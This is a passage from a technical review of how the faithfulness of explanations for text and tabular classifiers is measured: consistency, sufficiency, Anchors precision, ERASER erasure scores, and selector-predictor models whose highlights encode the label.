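Some of these reversals may come from missing matches. With signs only, SHAP produced about 44 distinct explanations per 100 Adult records and LIME about 22, so SHAP probably had more records without a match.

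Dasgupta and colleagues encourage users to try several simplifications and find the best one for their data, which is reasonable for finding a version of the explanations that a sample can check. But if an evaluator tries five versions and reports the highest score, that score partly reflects the search, and a comparison is unfair if one explainer gets more attempts than another. It is safer to evaluate the explanations in the form that readers will see. If a bank shows its customers SHAP scores with two decimals, the relevant estimate for Adult is 0.11, and a sample of this size can't verify those explanations.

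Dasgupta and colleagues didn't run this test on text. Their datasets have between 6 and 54 features, while the movie reviews contain 15,888 different words. If an explanation includes the words as well as their scores, the explanations of two reviews can match only when the reviews share every word whose score doesn't round to zero. Matches would probably be much rarer as a result.

### Precision on copies and on real texts

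Anchors avoids both problems, because a rule either applies to a text or doesn't, and its words need no rounding. Dasgupta and colleagues show that an anchor's local sufficiency is its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original text. Global sufficiency is the average precision of the anchors an explainer produces.

For the farm worker's census record discussed earlier, the broader rule required only an education level of at most 9, which corresponds to finishing high school. Its sufficiency, and therefore its precision, was 0.95. The stricter rule also required no capital gains and an "fnlwgt" of at most 116,736, and it scored 0.98 on both. The last condition is odd, because fnlwgt is a survey weight for how many people a record represents. It makes the rule much narrower without giving the farm worker any recognizable reason for the prediction.

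Both rules had a consistency of 1 because the model predicted a low income for all 2,364 records to which Anchors gave the broader rule and all 53 to which it gave the stricter one. The 389 exceptions to the broader rule were all among the 5,074 records that satisfied it but received a different explanation, so checking consistency alone would not have revealed them.

Sufficiency equals precision only if both refer to the same distribution of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues measure precision on real inputs, while the Anchors software measures it on altered copies of one input. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the values outside the anchor from real records, and the precision they measured on unseen records was close to their target of 0.95. Text is harder to handle. In their paper, they replace words with similar words of the same part of speech, but Lopardo and colleagues point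 out that the released software doesn't offer this option. By default, it inserts "UNK", which produces unrealistic sentences, although users can have a language model fill the gaps instead.

Copies made by deleting words also can't contain new words. If the classifier labels every copy of "a great film" from the earlier example that keeps "great" as positive, "great" has a precision of 1. Its sufficiency on the six reviews is only 2/3, because "not a great film" is negative and deleting words from "a great film" can't produce "not".

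Lopardo and colleagues found a case where the gap can be much larger. Their classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if the review has five copies of "very", Anchors usually returns only "good". The software replaces each occurrence independently with probability 1/2, so the probability that at least one "very" remains is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 0.97, which passes the threshold of 0.95. With four copies, the probability is 0.94, which is below the threshold, so "very" stays in the rule.

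The rule "good" then has a precision of 0.97 on the copies. On real reviews, its sufficiency is the share of reviews containing "good" that also contain "very", which would be 0.2 if one in five do. LIME doesn't have this problem, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

Precision can also be lower than sufficiency. Suppose a classifier needs both "must" and "see", and real reviews with "must" nearly always contain "see". "Must" then has high sufficiency, but its precision is only about 0.5 because half the copies lack "see". Anchors would add "see" to the rule, which lowers its coverage even though the rule doesn't need the word on real reviews.

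Anchors' consistency estimate can also fall when the model is confident. Changing a confident prediction takes many deletions, so many different short rules pass the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with the words that their theory predicts for a logistic regression model. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. The average overlap on Yelp reviews was 0.35, but 0.80 for reviews that the model classified with a probability below 0.75. If similar reviews get different rules, fewer rules repeat and the estimator counts more of them as zero, even though all of them may be precise.

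### The same explainers on two populations

Anchors came first in one of the two census populations and SHAP in the other. Both populations were random groups of Adult test records. Records with an income of at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of going into the first group, compared with 25% for records with a higher income. Dasgupta and colleagues compared Anchors with a threshold of 0.7, SHAP and LIME with one decimal, and a method that explains a prediction by the changes that would reverse it.

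SHAP's 0.885 in the second group is further above chance than Anchors' 0.934 in the first. About 90% of the first group had low incomes, so the chance level there is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, assuming the model predicts low incomes about as often as they occur. Anchors was therefore 63% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The second group was balanced, so its chance level is about 0.5, and SHAP was 77% of the way.

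A change in the mix of records can by itself change the scores. Suppose 95% of the records with a certain explanation have low incomes and the model predicts every income correctly. The explanation's consistency is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.91 in the full data. Low-income records are three times as likely as high-income ones to enter the first group, so their share rises to 98% there and consistency rises to 0.97. In the second group, their share falls to 86% and consistency to 0.76. The reverse happens for an explanation that mostly goes with high incomes. An explainer will therefore do better in the first group if its errors fall mainly among its low-income explanations, and better in the second if they fall mainly among its high-income explanations.

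## Scoring highlights by deleting or keeping the words

Consistency, sufficiency and anchor precision all measure how often predictions agree. The scores that DeYoung and colleagues made standard with ERASER measure the model's confidence instead. They need only one text and two extra runs of the model, one on the highlighted words and one on the rest, so they work even if the same highlight never appears in another text.

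### The two formulas

Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x. Let h be the highlighted words and x∖h the words that remain after deleting them. Then

erasure sufficiency = s(x) − s(h)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖h)

All the terms refer to the class predicted for the full text, even if the model would choose another class for the shortened text. Low values are good for erasure sufficiency and high values are good for comprehensiveness, and a highlight can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful" and either word alone is enough for a confident prediction, highlighting just "great" gives a good erasure sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score.

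For explainers that rank tokens, DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens, so a typical review's highlights would contain about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. Its shortest texts average 16 tokens, so 1% is less than one token and the result depends on how the software rounds.

Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, define it as 1 − max(0, s(x) − s(h)), where s(x) is the model's confidence on the full text and s(h) its confidence on the highlight alone. A highlight that raises confidence therefore gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the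 model's predictions instead of its confidence. A highlight earns a point for sufficiency if the prediction stays the same when the model sees only the highlighted words, and a point for comprehensiveness if the prediction changes when those words are removed.

Metzner and colleagues also tested whether the score could pick out good highlights. They trained two models to identify the site of a cancer from pathology reports, and added passages that specialists had highlighted as extra training examples. Dropping the least sufficient passages raised the first model's F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones, from 0.571 to 0.586. The second model's F1 barely changed (0.617 and 0.620), and a stricter cutoff lowered it to 0.610.

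### One review, several highlights

Suppose a bag-of-words model gives "great" a weight of 2, "moving" 1, "slow" −1 and every other word 0. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and converts the sum into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^−sum). For the review "a slow but great and moving film", the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With no words, the sum is 0 and the probability is 0.50.

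| Highlight | Confidence on these words | Erasure sufficiency | Confidence on the rest | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, moving | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| great | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Every word | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| First word ("a") | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| No word | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word gets the same scores as highlighting just "great". Only "great, moving" scores better, because it leaves out the one word that counts against the prediction. The first word has no weight in this model, so highlighting it alone scores the same as highlighting nothing.

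For any model, a highlight that marks every word has an erasure sufficiency of exactly 0, because it is the full text. That would normally be an excellent score. LIME, the best of the three explainers that DeYoung and colleagues tested on ERASER's film reviews, scored 0.093. The comprehensiveness of a full-text highlight is the null difference, which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on an empty input. Here it is 0.38. An empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.38 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

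The null difference can be small. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 on an empty input, an empty highlight gets a perfect erasure sufficiency. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found something close to this in a dataset of comments labeled for personal attacks. In comments without an attack, the words people highlighted were barely more informative to the model than no words. The paper therefore rescales both scores by the null difference, so that an empty highlight gets 0. This makes weak highlights easier to recognize. In the example, the first word then gets 0 on both scores. But rescaling doesn't penalize highlighting every word, which gets a perfect 1 on both.

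### Length budgets

Longer highlights generally score better. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) computed the two rescaled scores for the top 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tokens, and both scores improved as the percentage increased. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the highlight length, as ERASER does.

A budget rules out marking every word, so an explainer that gives all tokens the same score has to break the tie, for example by picking words from the start of the text or at random. With a budget of one word, highlighting a random word in the example review gives an average erasure sufficiency of 0.33 and an average comprehensiveness of 0.07, which is far worse than highlighting "great".

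DeYoung and colleagues included a random ranking for comparison, averaged over ten runs. The table shows three of their datasets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Suff." means erasure sufficiency, and "comp." means comprehensiveness.

| Explainer | Films, suff. | Films, comp. | BoolQ, suff. | BoolQ, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. |
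|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | −0.154 | 0.028 | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.487 | 0.081 |

On the film reviews, all three explainers clearly beat random tokens. On BoolQ, random tokens get an erasure sufficiency of 0.005, which looks nearly perfect and is better than attention and gradients. This is because deleting random words hardly changes this model's confidence on average (comprehensiveness is 0.000). The model was also poor, with an F1 score of 0.471. On e-SNLI, attention is worse than random on one score and better on the other.

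Different kinds of explanation also need to be compared at the same token count. An explanation made of phrases covers more tokens than one made of the same number of single words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore counts the distinct tokens in its phrase-based explanations and allows every other kind the same number.

A limit on how much an explainer can highlight doesn't restrict how it chooses the words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares LIME with a random search, which draws many random highlights of the permitted length and keeps the one with the best score. Both methods were allowed the same number of model runs, typically 1,000 per explanation. Random search had the better erasure sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to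 21.5 percentage points. It uses the model's output, so it isn't a trivial highlighter, but its only measure of importance is the score itself.

Instead of setting the highlight's length in advance, a test can use that length as the score. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted tokens from most to least important until the prediction changed, and recorded the share deleted. On film-review sentences, they had to delete 66% of the tokens in random order, 65% when ranked by gradient times input, and 55% when ranked by attention. The gradient ranking was almost no better than chance.

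They also trained models to direct their attention towards keywords, which lowered the figure for attention to 42%. But they report only one random baseline, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved or the new models change their predictions more readily when any words are deleted.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The bag-of-words model in the example treats "great" the same way with or without the other words, but a neural network trained on whole reviews may not. If the network's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the input is only "great", the other words may have carried evidence, or the drop may have occurred because the training data contained no one-word reviews. The main objection to erasure scores is that they can't distinguish between these explanations, because most fragments are out-of-distribution inputs.

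Models can also be too confident on strange inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stays the same. They shortened only the question in tasks about a paragraph or an image, and only the second sentence in tasks about pairs of sentences. Often just one or two words were left. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still gave the right answer when only "did" remained. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so as a highlight of the question, "did" has an erasure sufficiency of −0.13, better than that of the full question.

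People's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81% to 32% when they saw the reduced questions, and when they had to choose between a reduced question and one with randomly deleted words, they split almost evenly. This tests plausibility, so it doesn't prove that "did" is an unfaithful highlight. But even if the model can find the answer from "did" and the paragraph, that describes how it handles the reduced question, while a reader of a highlight wants to know how it handled the original one.

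Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't train models to give low confidence to meaningless text. They trained their models further to give uncertain predictions on reduced texts. The models kept their accuracy, and reduction stopped at an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3 for questions about paragraphs, but only 2.2 instead of 1.5 for sentence pairs.

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, removing the words clearly caused any fall in confidence. Their own objection is that a model has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so its response to them depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers it started from, whereas people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data.

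Their example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Testing a word's importance means replacing it with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word. A word's comprehensiveness is then the model's confidence in its predicted class given the word, minus its confidence in that class given the mask alone. The mask never appeared in training, so the second confidence is largely arbitrary, yet it affects every score.

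The method of removing a word also affects the result. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the token with a mask or blocked the network's attention to it. Cutting the token out of the text, as ERASER does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did, and setting its numerical representation to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using a mask did. These differences can't come from lost evidence, because every method removed the same tokens.

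Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words add evidence of their own. The choice of method still affects results for newer models. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them by retrieved text. For GPT-2 on Hindi, replacement raised the faithfulness score slightly, from 65.4% to 68.8%. For Llama 3.1, it lowered the score to 35.1% on Hindi and 37.3% on Chinese, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful".

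### Training on masked texts

The most direct solution is to train the classifier on shortened texts as well as full ones. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random, and kept the original label. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on shortened texts improved by up to 22.9 points. The differences between most removal methods almost disappeared.

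Erasure scores were often worse with the retrained models. For sentence pairs, the erasure sufficiency of the best highlights found by random search worsened from −0.015 with ordinary models to 0.154 with retrained ones. Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to reach when fragments are unfamiliar to the model, because more sets of words can then push its confidence towards 1 or 0. Some of the good scores for ordinary models therefore reflect their odd behavior on fragments.

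Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined the training by leaving half the texts in each batch intact and masking the other half at rates drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. Across 16 datasets, accuracy on full texts did not fall. On fully masked texts, which reveal only their length, a model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Ordinary models did worse, but the retrained ones reached that level. A statistical test of the models' internal activity also found masked texts consistently in-distribution only after the new training, though a few datasets were exceptions when every token was masked.

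Madsen and colleagues used such a model to mask the most important tokens step by step, recomputing the importance of the remaining tokens each time. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. On film-review sentences, a method that tests each word by masking it beat random masking by an average of 51.6 percentage points. Gradients beat random masking by 12.2 points, and one version of gradient times input was 3.7 points worse than random. The 51.6-point margin is large partly because the method separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, so masking its top-ranked words can push the model into the opposite answer.

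After this repair, the scores describe the retrained model, so they provide little information about an ordinary model already in use. The repair also doesn't affect a highlight that covers the full text. Computing that highlight's erasure sufficiency involves no fragment, so it still scores 0.

### Softer masking

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* addresses a different problem with deletion, which is that it treats all the highlighted tokens alike even if one scores far higher than the others. Its soft versions of the metrics blank out random parts of each token's numerical representation, in proportion to the token's score. In tests on several tasks, they gave the more faithful explanation the better score more consistently than full deletion did. *Noiser* (2025) applies these soft metrics to large language models and adds their two scores together.

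Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness avoid having to choose a cutoff, but a partly blanked word is not an ordinary input either. They also allow the full-text loophole if an explainer may give every token the maximum score, because soft sufficiency then keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness removes it.

### Comparing scores between models

Even with familiar inputs, two models can get different scores for equally good explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with models small enough to calculate by hand. Each takes four words and outputs 1 when all four are present. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in output over four steps, deleting one word at each step, starting with the most important.

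If the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting them in that order lowers the model's score by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. If they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.90. Both rankings are perfectly faithful, and the second model's average is higher only because it relies on fewer words.

The same happens in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst possible order of deletion gets 0 and the best gets 1. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, but an approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

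The rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explainers for a given model. For erasure sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between old and new scores, which is 1 if the order stays the same, was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for explainers. Erasure sufficiency on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, was an exception, with correlations of 1.0 for models and 0.86 for explainers. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models without such a correction, including the one by Chrysostomou and Aletras.

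A rescaled score still needs a random baseline. The next table gives the comprehensiveness limits for the four small models in the paper. This report adds the random-order columns, calculated from the paper's formulas by averaging over all 24 deletion orders. Each of x₁ to x₄ is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not.

| Model output | Worst to best score | Random order | Random order, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
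| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 to 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 to 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A random order scores 0.33 when either of two words is enough and 0.67 when the model needs both. A rescaled score of 0.44 would therefore beat chance for the model that needs only one of the two words, but fall below chance for the others. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explainer achieved a comprehensiveness of 0.44 for one network, compared with 0.75 for another. Edin and colleagues tested eight explainers but no random order, so it is unclear whether 0.44 is better than chance.

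### Pruned language models

Researchers still use the original ERASER scores for large language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used them to study pruning, which removes parts of a model to reduce the computation needed to run it. They took five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 attention layers from each, one at a time, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They explained 200 texts from each of eight datasets with LIME and Kernel SHAP and averaged the scores over the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

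Removing eight layers usually preserved accuracy but often changed the erasure scores considerably. The table shows three cases with LIME, two of them on SST-2 film reviews.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Erasure sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.836 | 0.145 | 0.344 |
| | 8 | 0.830 | 0.157 | 0.316 |
| | 16 | 0.501 | 0.053 | −0.003 |
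| Llama-3 8B, SST-2 | 0 | 0.776 | 0.097 | 0.105 |
| | 8 | 0.763 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| | 16 | 0.491 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| Llama-2 7B, SST-2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| | 12 | 0.491 | −0.110 | −0.012 |
| | 16 | 0.491 | 0.115 | 0.246 |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. The first case fits this conclusion, since comprehensiveness falls from 0.344 to almost zero. But in the second case, comprehensiveness more than doubles as the model's accuracy drops to chance level. In the third, accuracy stays at about 0.49 throughout, probably because the model gives nearly every sentence the same label, yet comprehensiveness ranges from −0.012 to 0.246.

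These changes could come from LIME's choice of words or from how each model's confidence responds to any missing words. Tropeano and colleagues note that a general loss of confidence tends to lower both scores. Scoring random highlights at each stage of pruning would help separate these causes, but the study lists only LIME and Kernel SHAP as explainers. It also doesn't rescale the scores, although pruning changes the model and two of the study's authors had worked on *Normalized AOPC*.

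### Highlights that language models choose themselves

A language model can also highlight words itself when asked which ones support its answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such highlights with those from human annotators and from two computed methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens.

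They tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on sentences from film reviews and on news articles that may contain signs of forced labor, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. They masked the chosen tokens step by step and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

The gap closed fastest for the models' own highlights, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. It closed almost as fast for human highlights and generally more slowly for the computed methods. Those methods often ranked formatting markers highest, such as the marker that opens the text, which the network needs for its internal processing. In the news articles, the gap sometimes shrank and then widened again as more words were deleted. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the evidence around it.

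The comparison favors the models' own highlights and the human ones. Both are unranked sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by repeatedly choosing the token, or the three tokens in longer texts, whose removal closed the gap most. This ranking uses the same quantity as the score, while the computed methods had to use their own rankings.

When the researchers masked the models' own highlights in random order, the early drop was much smaller. This baseline measures how much the ranking contributes, but not whether the models chose good words, because the words are the same in both cases. Testing the choice of words would require drawing the same number of random words from the text and ranking them in the same favorable way.

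## Highlights that encode the label

Some classifiers choose the highlight first and then base the prediction on it alone. This doesn't guarantee a faithful highlight, because the choice of tokens can itself reveal the label. For example, a model can learn to highlight a comma in every review it considers negative. The comma then signals "negative" to the part of the model that makes the prediction, but doesn't explain why the review was considered negative.

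### Selector-predictor models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the standard design, which uses two neural networks, in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). The selector reads the full text, chooses which tokens to keep and hides the rest. The predictor receives only the kept tokens and outputs the class. The training data need labels but no marked words. Training adjusts both networks together so that the prediction matches the label, with penalties for keeping many tokens and for keeping scattered ones.

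Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, uses the term selector-predictor for models in which a selector chooses the words that a predictor sees. A word hidden from the predictor can still influence the prediction, because the selector reads it when choosing what to highlight. In Camburu's example, the selector highlights only "very" in reviews that contain "very good", and the predictor gives them the top score of 1. In reviews that contain "not good", the selector highlights only "not", and the predictor gives them −0.8. "Good" matters in both cases but is never highlighted.

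Camburu recommends running the whole model again on the highlighted words. Given only "very", the model in the example marks nothing and returns 0 instead of 1, which shows that the highlight left out a word the prediction depended on. Rerunning only the predictor would give the same output as before, because its input would be the same, so erasure sufficiency calculated that way is perfect for every selector-predictor model.

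### A code made of punctuation

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe an extreme case in which the selector highlights a single comma if the review is negative and a single full stop if it is positive. The predictor only has to learn which punctuation mark goes with which class, so the model is as accurate as the selector's own classification of the review. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a positional version, in which the selector highlights the first word for one class and the last word for the other. Both are label codes, meaning that the choice of token or position signals the class regardless of what the token means.

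The highlight is faithful to the predictor, which did rely on the comma. But the selector had already determined the label, perhaps from the word "dull", and the highlight doesn't show that. Camburu's check could miss this code. If the selector must mark one token and the input is a lone comma, it marks the comma and the prediction stays negative.

### The comma code under consistency and sufficiency

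Suppose a model that uses the comma code classifies half of the reviews as positive and half as negative. The model predicts negative for every review with a highlighted comma and positive for every review with a highlighted full stop, so consistency is exactly 1. Consistency is also easy to verify, because there are only two highlights. In a sample of 20 reviews, the chance that no other review shares a given review's highlight is (1/2)¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

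For sufficiency, a highlighted comma applies to every review that contains a comma. All the negative reviews contain one, since the selector could not have marked it otherwise. Let s be the share of positive reviews that contain a comma, and assume that the same share of negative reviews contain a full stop. Then

sufficiency = 1/(1 + s)

If every review contains both marks, this is 0.5, which is chance. It is 0.53 if s is 90% and 0.67 if s is 50%. Requiring the comma to be in the same position would change little, because reviews whose seventh token is a comma, for example, are probably about half positive too.

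Someone who used only consistency would prefer the comma code to Top Coefficient, which had an estimated consistency of 0.69 on movie reviews. Someone who used only sufficiency would reject the code but could not distinguish it from an empty highlight, which also scores 0.5, or from First Word, which scored 0.48. The two scores together show where the information comes from. A consistency of 1 means that the highlight reveals the prediction, and a sufficiency of 0.5 means that the presence of the marked token does not, so the information must come from the selector's choice of which token to mark.

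The gap is smaller when one class is much more common. If the model classifies 90% of reviews as positive and every review contains both marks, sufficiency is still at the chance level, which is now 0.82.

Rerunning the whole model to measure comprehensiveness can also reveal that the highlights encode the label. After the highlighted comma is removed, the selector can highlight another comma in the same review, so the prediction doesn't change.

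### Why training can lead to a code

Selector-predictor training rewards accurate predictions from few tokens, and a selector can achieve this by encoding the label in its choice of tokens. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a lemma for inputs that have D features, such as words or pixels, and fully determine which of at most D classes they belong to. If each additional marked feature adds to the penalty, the best possible selector-predictor model marks at most one feature per input.

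The proof constructs a code that assigns each class its own position. The selector determines the class and marks its position, and the predictor identifies the class from that position without using the feature's value. This gives perfect accuracy with one feature, so a solution that marks two or more can only be worse. If the input doesn't fully determine the class, combinations of positions can also encode probabilities.

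The lemma describes the best solution under the training objective, which real training may not reach. A one-word highlight is also not always a code, since a single word such as "dull" may be enough evidence for the label. But under the objective, a highlight of genuine evidence scores no better than a code of the same length, and it scores worse whenever it needs more words.

Jethani and colleagues found a clear case of highlights encoding the label in images of handwritten digits. They used L2X, an explainer that trains its selector and predictor together, to mark one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image.

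*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on folded rationalization, describes how a code can start by accident. Early in training, the selector marks tokens more or less at random and may by chance mark hyphens more often in negative reviews. The predictor learns that a hyphen means "negative", which rewards the selector for marking more hyphens. In one of the paper's examples, a standard model highlighted only "-" in a long review of a beer's aroma and correctly classified the review as negative. Slowing the predictor's learning helped, and highlights agreed best with human ones when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

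*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) points out that highlights can encode the label even if the dataset has no misleading patterns. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the predictor sees only the tokens that the selector marks. If the selector marks full stops mainly in positive reviews, a marked full stop is good evidence that the review is positive. In statistical terms, a token and the label can be independent in the data but dependent given the selector.

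In a partial test of how highlights come to encode the label, researchers trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained little evidence about the label.

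This is weaker evidence for a code than it may seem. The selector was not rewarded for choosing differently for the two classes, so the predictor may have reached 95% mostly by memorizing fragments, and its accuracy was much lower on new reviews. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because a model trained on full reviews had never seen such inputs. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on a random 10% of the words in beer reviews, it predicted the rating for appearance with 65.7% accuracy. The 95% result does show that a predictor can fit meaningless selections, which is the first step towards a code.

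### Color words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues also looked for codes in Lei and colleagues' original model. They used sentences about the appearance of a beer, counted scores above 0.5 as positive, and penalized highlights that covered more than 20% of the words or had more than three pieces. The selector tended to choose color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

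One positive beer review described a "dark-brown/black color with a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the foam left on the glass. The standard model highlighted only "dark-brown/black color". A version with the repair described below highlighted "huge tan" and "thick lacing". The repaired version's overall accuracy was 80.4%.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector split the color words into two groups, one for each class. Most of these reviews begin with a color, so the selector nearly always has one to choose. Such a code would fail on some new reviews, which fits the lower accuracy. But drinkers may also prefer some colors, in which case "yellow" could be real evidence for a low rating. The accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, especially since the classes in this test were not balanced. One would have to know how well the colors predict the rating when the selector doesn't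 choose them.

### Starting from a first-token code

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training the selector to encode the class label before the main training. Using reviews of a beer's palate, or how it feels in the mouth, they trained the selector to mark the first token in reviews of one class and leave it unmarked in reviews of the other. They stopped once the first token's mask matched the correct class in a chosen share of cases, then trained the selector together with a new predictor as usual.

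The table compares the standard model with the repaired version. F1 measures how well the highlight overlaps with the words people marked, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first row shows ordinary training without a planted code.

| Minimum accuracy of the planted code | Standard, accuracy | Standard, F1 | Repair, accuracy | Repair, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 90.0% | 65.5 | 89.7% | 67.0 |
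| 60% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

With the strongest code, the F1 between the standard model's highlights and the human ones fell to 8.8. Random highlights of the same length would get about 13, assuming people marked about an eighth of the words. The model's accuracy was still 87.6%, so the problem would have been almost undetectable from accuracy alone.

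F1 measures plausibility, so a low score doesn't by itself prove that a highlight is unfaithful. A low score also doesn't show whether the final model still used the first token or had switched to another signal, since the model's highlights covered 14.7% of the words. But the planted code was right only about 75% of the time, so the model must have found a better signal during training, and that signal was mostly outside the passages about palate.

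### EVAL-X

One way to test for a code is to have a different model predict the label from the highlights. Training that model on the highlights themselves doesn't work, because it would learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead train the evaluator on random selections. Their method, EVAL-X, has three steps:

1. For each training text, keep each token with probability 1/2, regardless of what the text says, and mask the rest.
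2. Train a model to predict the label from what is left. The selection is random, so the model can learn only from the visible tokens.
3. Give this model the explainer's highlights and measure how often it predicts the right label.

With the comma code, the evaluator was trained on reviews of both classes that contain commas, so from a lone comma it can only predict the class at about chance level. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. INVASE is another explainer that trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' fix, trains the predictor on random selections, as is done for EVAL-X.

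| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

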